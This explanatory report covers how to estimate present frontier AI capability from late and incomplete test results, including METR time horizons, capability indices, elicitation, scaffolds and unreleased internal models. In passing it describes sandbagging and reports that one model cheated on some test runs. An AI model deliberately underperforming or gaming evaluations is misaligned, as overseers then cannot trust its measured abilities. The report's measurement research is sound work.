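# Estimating the current frontier of AI capabilities when testing is incomplete and the strongest models are unreleased

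## What it means to estimate the present AI frontier

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the best performance that any existing AI system can deliver at a given date. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the systems at or near it. People outside those companies must infer where it is from test results, which are often weeks or months old, and from what the companies choose to disclose. The strongest systems may be missing from both. Estimating the present frontier means using this partial record to produce a figure, with a range around it, for what the best AI can do today. This differs from forecasting because the systems already exist.

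### Nowcasting

Economists estimate the present in much the same way, using what they call a nowcast, an estimate of the current value of something whose direct measurements are late or incomplete. The word came from meteorology, but as Banbura, Giannone and Reichlin pointed out in *Nowcasting* (2010), weather forecasters already know today's weather, while economists have to predict the present and even the recent past.

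The standard example is gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. US statisticians publish their first figure for a quarter about a month after it ends, and central bankers often cannot wait that long. Nowcasters therefore use data that come out sooner, such as monthly figures for industrial production and household spending, and business surveys, which come out earlier still. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) reports that surveys matter a great deal early in a quarter, when no production data exist yet, so an indicator's timeliness matters as well as the strength of its link to GDP. It also reports that nowcasts become more accurate as data accumulate over the quarter.

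The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), a model from a regional bank of the US central bank, shows what to expect of the method. Six or seven times a month, it estimates 13 components of GDP separately, filling in missing months statistically, and adds them up. Its estimate of annualized growth for the first quarter of 2026 fell from an initial 3.1% on February 20 to 1.3% on April 9. Between 2011 and mid-2025, its final estimates before the official figures were off by an average of 0.77 percentage points. Some errors are much larger, such as the one for the last quarter of 2025, when official growth was 1.4%, 1.6 points below the final nowcast (investingLive, 2026).

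AI capability needs similar treatment because its measurements also come late. METR, a Berkeley group that tests AI models on software tasks, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can delay its measurements for some time after a model's release, and that it skips some releases entirely. Academic studies lag further. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many tests. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a full version apart, differ by 7.9 points. Most papers give no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to infer it. Among the 746 papers that state one, the median gap was 3.52 points.

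Estimating the AI frontier is harder than nowcasting GDP in one respect. Economists can eventually check their nowcasts against an official quarterly figure, but no such figure exists for AI. The nearest equivalent is a backtest, in which an estimator checks an old estimate after a company releases or describes a model it already had some months before. This may be impossible for models that are never released.

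### Scores, agents and capabilities

Most of the evidence consists of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, and random guessing would earn 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025.

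Multiple-choice questions test a model more or less by itself, but much current testing concerns agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as AIs that can plan, carry out tasks of several steps and act on their surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work, with little or no human oversight. To work this way, a model needs extra software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. The same model will often score higher with a better scaffold, so an agent's score reflects the model and scaffold together.

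Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts this into a formula. In simplified form:

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + error

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, p the prompts or agent procedure, r the computing power the model is allowed to use on the task, and j the judge or scoring rule. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark, and each observation is made on one date. The same model's score can change if p, r, j, the benchmark, its version or the date changes.

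The estimate concerns capability, or what a system can do, rather than propensity, or what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two mathematically. More of a capability always raises the chance of success at a task that requires it, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. In the paper's example, a system that prefers red must pick the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would do so. The system may be able to compare the sums in both cases.

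Propensities matter to a capability estimate because they distort scores. A model that tends to refuse certain requests will fail questions it could have answered. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, perhaps to avoid restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging.

### The public and the internal frontier

The public frontier is the best performance shown by any model that outsiders can use or test. The internal frontier is the best performance of any model that exists, including models that only their developer's staff can use. By definition, the internal frontier is never behind the public one, and the gap between them is the internal lead.

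Companies' internal models are normally somewhat ahead of their public ones, because after training a model they test it, adjust it for public use and build the infrastructure to serve it cheaply. Staff can use the model in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition and was still months from release. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates the lead at about two months for early 2026. This figure is best treated as a rough starting value, because the institute is an advocacy group that wants the US government to see these models, and a single average can hide large differences between companies.

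Companies now give some models to selected partners, such as cyber defenders, before or instead of a general release. This report counts those models as part of the public frontier, though most people cannot use them. It counts models that outsiders examine only in confidential audits as internal. For example, from February 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

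### From a published score to an estimate

An estimator can treat the problem as bookkeeping. Start from a published score and correct it for each known reason why it differs from the quantity of interest:

internal frontier today ≈ published score + elicitation gap − contamination and cheating + progress since the score's date + internal lead

The public frontier leaves out the last term. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do with better elicitation.

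| Correction | Why the score needs it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | Weak prompts, few tools, a small computing budget or sandbagging held the score down | Up |
| Contamination | The model met test items or answers before or during the test | Down |
| Cheating | The model exploited a loophole instead of doing the task | Down |
| Progress since the score's date | Companies have released better models in the meantime | Up |
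| Internal lead | Companies have stronger models that they have not released | Up (internal frontier only) |

Each of these can change the estimate substantially. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, warn that test questions in a model's training data can inflate its scores. The starting score can also be very uncertain. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours (its "time horizon"), but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

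As a hypothetical example, suppose that the best public models gain one point a month on some scale, and that the latest usable score, from four months ago, is 150. Better elicitation would have raised that score by 3 points, and leaked test items inflated it by 2. Adding 4 points for four months of progress puts the public frontier at 150 + 3 − 2 + 4 = 155. If internal models are two months ahead of public ones, the internal frontier is 157.

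That total may well be too high, because the corrections overlap. The trend of one point a month came from published scores, and the testers were improving their scaffolds throughout that period. If a third of the monthly gain came from better scaffolds, then 2 of the 6 points added for progress and internal lead are already included in the elicitation correction, and the estimate for the internal frontier should be 155.

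Other pairs of corrections can cause the same problem. Someone who says that companies are "six months ahead of the published scores" has probably included the age of the scores, so adding four months for that age would count it twice. Better elicitation can also increase cheating, because a model with internet access and many attempts has more chances to find a leaked answer. Part of the apparent gain may then have to be subtracted.

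Even within elicitation, the effects of separate weaknesses cannot simply be added together. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine weaknesses in a test each left a model with 90% of its performance, only 39% would remain (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). They present this as an illustration and caution that real factors interact. For example, extra computing power can make up for some of the performance lost to a poor scaffold, in which case adding computing power and improving the scaffold together raises performance by less than the sum of their separate gains.

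### Several frontiers

The single number used so far for the frontier is a simplification, because no system is equally good at everything and the best system for one kind of work may be mediocre at another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems answering expert-level science questions but struggling to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. An estimate for mathematics should not be applied to another field, such as laboratory biology, without separate evidence.

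An estimate of the frontier also depends on how much is spent on each task. Many models do better when they can use more computing power, and Costa notes that tests at one fixed budget can understate what systems can do or even change their ranking. For example, the best model at $1 per task may not be the best at $1,000.

An estimate of the frontier also depends on how reliable a system has to be. The October 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had a 50% success rate on some coding tasks that take people over two hours. Four months later, their 2026 report described agents as able to complete some half-hour tasks "reliably". These findings are consistent, since a system that succeeds half the time on long tasks may be dependable only on much shorter ones. Both figures are out of date, but anyone quoting a newer one still has to give the success rate that goes with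 it.

### Who needs the estimate

Forecasters need an estimate of the present frontier because any error in the starting point carries into the projection. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a forecaster who starts from half the true length will predict every later milestone seven months too late. Forecasters have little public data to check their starting point against. Costa assembled data on a selected sample of 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from a single METR measurement programme, so an error in METR's method could affect most of them.

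Regulators often need to know whether a rule still covers the systems it was meant for. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to test powerful models for up to 30 days before developers plan to release them to other trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute objects that this leaves out models that companies use only internally. How much that matters depends on how far those models are ahead of the released ones. A two-week lead would be a minor problem, but a one-year lead would mean that officials were testing models far behind the ones in use. The level of reliability that matters also depends on the threat. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success, whereas a hospital or a bank needs a system that works nearly every time.

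Safety researchers have reason to care about the internal frontier in its own right, because some of the harms they study do not require a release. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" in a post that Axios quoted in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He is concerned that a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests, before the public frontier has moved.

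## Choosing what to measure and finding where the tests stop

An estimator needs a common scale for these corrections before adding them together. Percentages on a single benchmark are a poor choice because they can barely rise once models answer nearly everything correctly, as on MMLU. Testers also drop old benchmarks once models master them, so old and new models have few tests in common.

Time horizons and capabilities indices such as the ECI work better here. A time horizon gives the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a human, and a capabilities index combines many benchmarks.

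### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

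METR then hired skilled professionals and timed them doing the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimated the length.

Next, the AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which can be written as:

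p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are chosen to maximize the probability of the observed passes and fails. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a hypothetical model produces these results:

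| Task length | Success rate | Odds of success | Odds × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 16 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 1 hour | 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 | 4 hours |

The last column is the same in every row, so a curve with β = 1 and h = 4 hours fits perfectly. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. A flatter curve with β = 0.5 and the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

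Real results are much less tidy. To get a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples its data many times (first the task families, then the tasks, then the attempts) and refits the curve each time. METR estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

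A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals came to each task with little background, so ten hours of their work is not equivalent to ten hours of an experienced employee's. When METR compared contractors with the people who maintained its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. If that ratio held elsewhere, work that takes a newcomer ten hours would take someone who knew the code between about half an hour and two hours.

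The figures also apply only to software work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its software tasks are unusually clean, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier ones.

### Capabilities indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human timings. It uses a formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

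expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR uses the same S-shaped curve. But as Kwa and colleagues explain, METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, whereas item response theory infers difficulty from the test-takers' own results.

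Because the formula puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, it can compare models that have never taken the same test. For example, if benchmarks A and B both have α = 1, an old model that scores 50% on A has a capability equal to A's difficulty, and both can be set to 0. A middle model scores 88% on A, which puts it at 2. It scores only 27% on B, which puts B's difficulty at 3. A new model tested only on B scores 73%, which puts it at 4, four units ahead of the old model.

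The comparison depends on the middle model. Suppose it scored 50% on B because its testers used a better scaffold there than on A. B's difficulty would then come out at 2 instead of 3, and the new model would drop to 3 though its own score had not changed. In a real index, many models share many benchmarks, which dilutes such errors, but less so for the newest and hardest benchmarks because they have the fewest results.

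An index can keep measuring progress as long as someone writes harder tests. But its units have no meaning of their own, since multiplying every value by ten and adjusting α to match would leave all the predictions unchanged. Readers therefore need reference points, such as the difference in score between two familiar models.

A single number is also weak evidence of how well a model can do any particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the ECI. The two models in the title had the highest ECI scores of all, yet none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

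For most estimates, the index is better for ranking models and measuring how fast they improve, because it draws on more tests. The time horizon is better for explaining what a level of ability means in practice, at least in software.

### How much the analysis changes the answer

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a horizon can depend on decisions made after the testing is over. METR first published a figure of about 14.5 hours in February 2026. Within two weeks it had found a mistake in its curve fitting and lowered the figure to just under 12. In a note that March, METR tried several other reasonable analyses of the same model:

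| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published figure | about 14 h 30 min |
| After correcting the fitting mistake | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

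The fitting mistake was a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long.

A similar effect explains why the 50% horizon falls when METR gives the model extra passes on easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make a flatter curve fit better. Removing those failures makes the fitted curve steeper, which cuts the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Across recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

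The human times are another source of error. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than listed. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

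The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

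Most of METR's alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons, but other analysts have found reasons to raise them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by ErnestScribbler (2026), notes that METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts lengthens the estimated task times and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The post also found that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

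Doubling times are much steadier than the horizons themselves because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. They changed by less than 10% in every version ErnestScribbler tried. An estimator can therefore trust the rate of progress on METR's scale more than the level.

That applies only while the set of tasks stays the same. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. Comparing the new figure for GPT-5 with the old one for GPT-4 would give a ratio of 25, which matches neither suite. The change also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from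 165 days to 131.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the rise was close to steady, which is reassuring for estimates of recent models, though few very long tasks exist to test it.

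### Where the test runs out

METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but human timings for only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is near or beyond the longest task lengths in the data. The suite is then close to saturation, where the best models nearly always pass.

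Suppose a suite's ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, and a model passes seven of them. With β = 1, the formula puts the model's 50% horizon at 16 × 7/3, or about 37 hours. One fewer pass would lower the estimate to 24 hours, and one more would raise it to 64. Ten passes would give no upper limit at all. The estimate also depends on the slope. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which would raise the estimate for seven passes to 66 hours.

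The same result constrains the lower end of the estimate quite well. With β = 1, a model whose true horizon was four hours would pass about 20% of 16-hour tasks, and its chance of passing seven or more out of ten would be less than one in a thousand. Near its ceiling, a test can therefore establish a model's minimum ability but not how far the model exceeds it.

This explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 extended so much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her reaction was reasonable, because a measurement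 too imprecise to establish the horizon can still be good evidence that an earlier estimate was too low.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored further into the unreliable range. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

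A horizon of "at least 16 hours" can have an interval starting at 8.5 hours because the two figures reflect different limits of the testing. METR trusts its suite only up to 16 hours, and the lower bound of 8.5 allows for the possibility that the tasks happened to favor the model. The lower bound is the better figure for anyone who needs one that the evidence firmly supports. A good report would give the estimate as "16 hours or more", state the interval, and add that the upper end is not very informative because the suite has so few tasks of that length.

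The 16 should not be treated as an ordinary measurement when fitting a trend. Statisticians call it a censored reading, meaning that the true value is known to exceed a limit, but not by how much. To fit a trend, they use the probability that the true value is above the limit instead of the probability that it equals the limit. Treating the limit as the true value would make progress appear to stop once models reached it. It would also suggest that Mythos Preview was only a third better than Opus 4.6, when the real difference could be much larger.

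When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated, and it considered none of these a robust measurement (METR, 2026). METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research. An outside estimator whose main test can no longer measure the strongest models can do the same, preferably giving a wider range than before.

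### Longer and less tidy tests

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to create, and timing people on them is even more expensive. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, avoids some of the cost by using existing software. In each of its 25 tasks, a model must rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code, though it can run the program, read its documentation and look at some example tests. According to Epoch AI, a solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original program's on every test, including hidden tests that make up about a third of the total.

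The tasks in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* are far longer than those in METR's main suite. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch believes an unaided engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they failed under the strict rule that every test must pass. Another task ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

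The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark launched, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Epoch's results quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The benchmark could therefore still separate models that were hard to tell apart on METR's main suite. These scores are not comparable with those on Epoch's current leaderboard, which leaves out the smallest programs and allows ten times as many tokens on most tasks.

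MirrorCode is good evidence that the best models can finish some very long tasks, but it does not show that Opus 4.7 had a time horizon of several weeks. This is mainly because the work suits AI agents unusually well. The original program is a complete specification, and the model can check its progress at any moment. Most projects that take people weeks offer neither advantage, so the results do not show how the models would do on long tasks in general. Epoch's estimate for gotree is also a judgement rather than a measured time, and at 40 hours a week it ranges from 80 to 680 hours. The model may also have seen the original code in training, although Epoch's checks suggest that memory does not explain most of the results.

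METR addressed less tidy work in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

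In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. OpenAI similarly reported that week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

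These findings are a reason to keep at least two estimates of the frontier, one for work that a program can check and one for work that needs human judgement. There is much less evidence for the second. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Best-case or dependable performance

METR's time horizons depend heavily on the chosen success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, where METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Part of that gap may come from the curve fitting, since removing the failures on easy tasks lowers the 50% horizon to about nine hours and raises the 80% horizon to a little over two.

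The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in the original study. Someone estimating one horizon can therefore use the other's growth rate, but not its value.

The same average success rate can come from very different patterns of success and failure. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 might therefore complete about two-thirds of these tasks if someone could keep retrying and recognise a correct answer, but it could be trusted with only one-third if every attempt had to succeed.

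*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google researchers published the exam in November. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

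The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% when only one of four tries had to succeed. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient rule and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

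Simple probability would predict much of the drop among the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the results do not give a failure rate for everyday use. But they show that models with nearly perfect scores on single tries can still differ a lot in dependability.

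No comparable measurement exists for long tasks, because high success rates are very hard to test. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped success rates at 98%, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

A claim that a model can do hours of work with 99% reliability needs direct evidence from that kind of work, such as a long record of checked results. Extending the fitted curve is not enough, because the result depends heavily on β. In the hypothetical example above, with a 50% horizon of four hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 2.4 minutes if β is 1 and about 1.5 seconds if β is 0.5.

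## Getting a model's best performance out of it

A model's score also depends on the prompts, tools and budget used to test it. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a score published without those details describes only a testing configuration.

Estimating the frontier requires the best result a model can deliver, but most benchmarks report an average over many tasks under one fixed set-up. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that finding the best case calls for a different kind of test. A few long runs can be enough, and unlike in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, a person can step in when the agent meets a refusal, a server failure or a CAPTCHA (a web test meant to keep programs out).

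### Five methods, from cheap to expensive

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since five points on one may be a bigger improvement than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score using some technique, and training would have needed an estimated C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. They ran no experiments of their own, and each gain applied to particular tasks, whereas more training tends to help with everything. The models are also long out of date, but testers still use the same methods.

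The easiest method is to change the prompt. A tester can add a few solved examples or ask the model to work step by step. Davidson and colleagues estimate that adding examples improved performance on one set of language tasks as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would. For step-by-step working, the equivalent increase was more than 9-fold on many benchmarks. These gains shrink once a model works that way without being asked, as companies now train their models to do. Wording still matters when a model misreads the task or gives a correct answer in the wrong format. The AI Security Institute's checklist for testers includes finding and fixing such glaring failures.

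The next method is to let the model try several times and keep the best answer. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeated attempts help less when the model fails some tasks every time, as METR found with GPT-5, and each extra attempt adds less as the model starts to repeat its mistakes. The method also requires a way to recognise the right answer. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to each maths problem and submitted the best. The gain was above 26, but answering each question cost about 200 times as much.

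Tools can do work that a model does badly. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator and a search engine among its tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. A better scaffold can also improve a model's performance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with a simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The paper therefore gives two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong. The comparison was not controlled, because the top scaffolds typically use more computing power and include advice specific to the benchmark.

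A larger inference budget lets the model explore, check its work and start again. More budget stops helping when the model has no new approaches to try or needs a fact that it cannot look up or work out.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task, demands the most skill and access. Davidson and colleagues found that it usually cost less than 1% of the original training. The gains can be very large. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text, at about 10% of the training cost, produced a gain above 67 in mathematics. Gains shrink when good examples run out. Enough fine-tuning also teaches the model new skills, so an estimator should count only as much fine-tuning as the people of interest could plausibly do themselves.

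### Controlled comparisons of scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered his predictions and then tested how much the scaffold matters when the model and questions stay the same. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models each tried 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds. The simplest, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second has a planner, an actor and a rater that can send work back. The third writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

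The first prediction was that at least one model would show a gap of ten percentage points or more between its best and worst scaffolds on the easier questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 23 points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points.

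Starace also predicted smaller gaps for stronger models. The table leaves out the faulty attempts. Its last column, calculated from his results, compares only the two scaffolds with identical tools.

| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions | Gap on harder questions, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 3 |
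| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Among Anthropic's models, stronger models had smaller gaps on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest model had the largest gap. Starace therefore rejected the prediction. The last column makes that conclusion less secure, because Opus's gap almost disappears when ReAct is excluded. ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, so Opus's 28-point gap may come mostly from the difference in tools. Gemini's 11-point gap is better evidence that the procedure itself can still matter for a strong model.

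When correcting a score, it makes little difference whether the tools or the procedure held the model back. But the exact sizes of these effects may differ in normal use, because Starace ran every model with extended reasoning switched off.

More elaborate scaffolds don't always improve a model's score or cost more. A scaffold that plans everything first halved Haiku's score on the easier questions, from 46% to 23%. On the harder questions, the same scaffold gave Gemini the best score of any combination of model and scaffold, 86%, and the lowest cost, $0.23 per correct answer.

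Comparisons based on only a few tasks can easily mislead. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 27 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, and repeating one run with the same set-up moved the score from 73% to 87%.

These effects may change systems' scores without changing their order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers some support for this. It tests how well a subset of tasks predicts full results, using data from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. For scaffolds not used to build the predictions, the predicted order still matched the real one closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The scores were harder to predict, and the predictions explained only 65% of their variation, compared with 90% when other agents with the same scaffold could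 be in the data.

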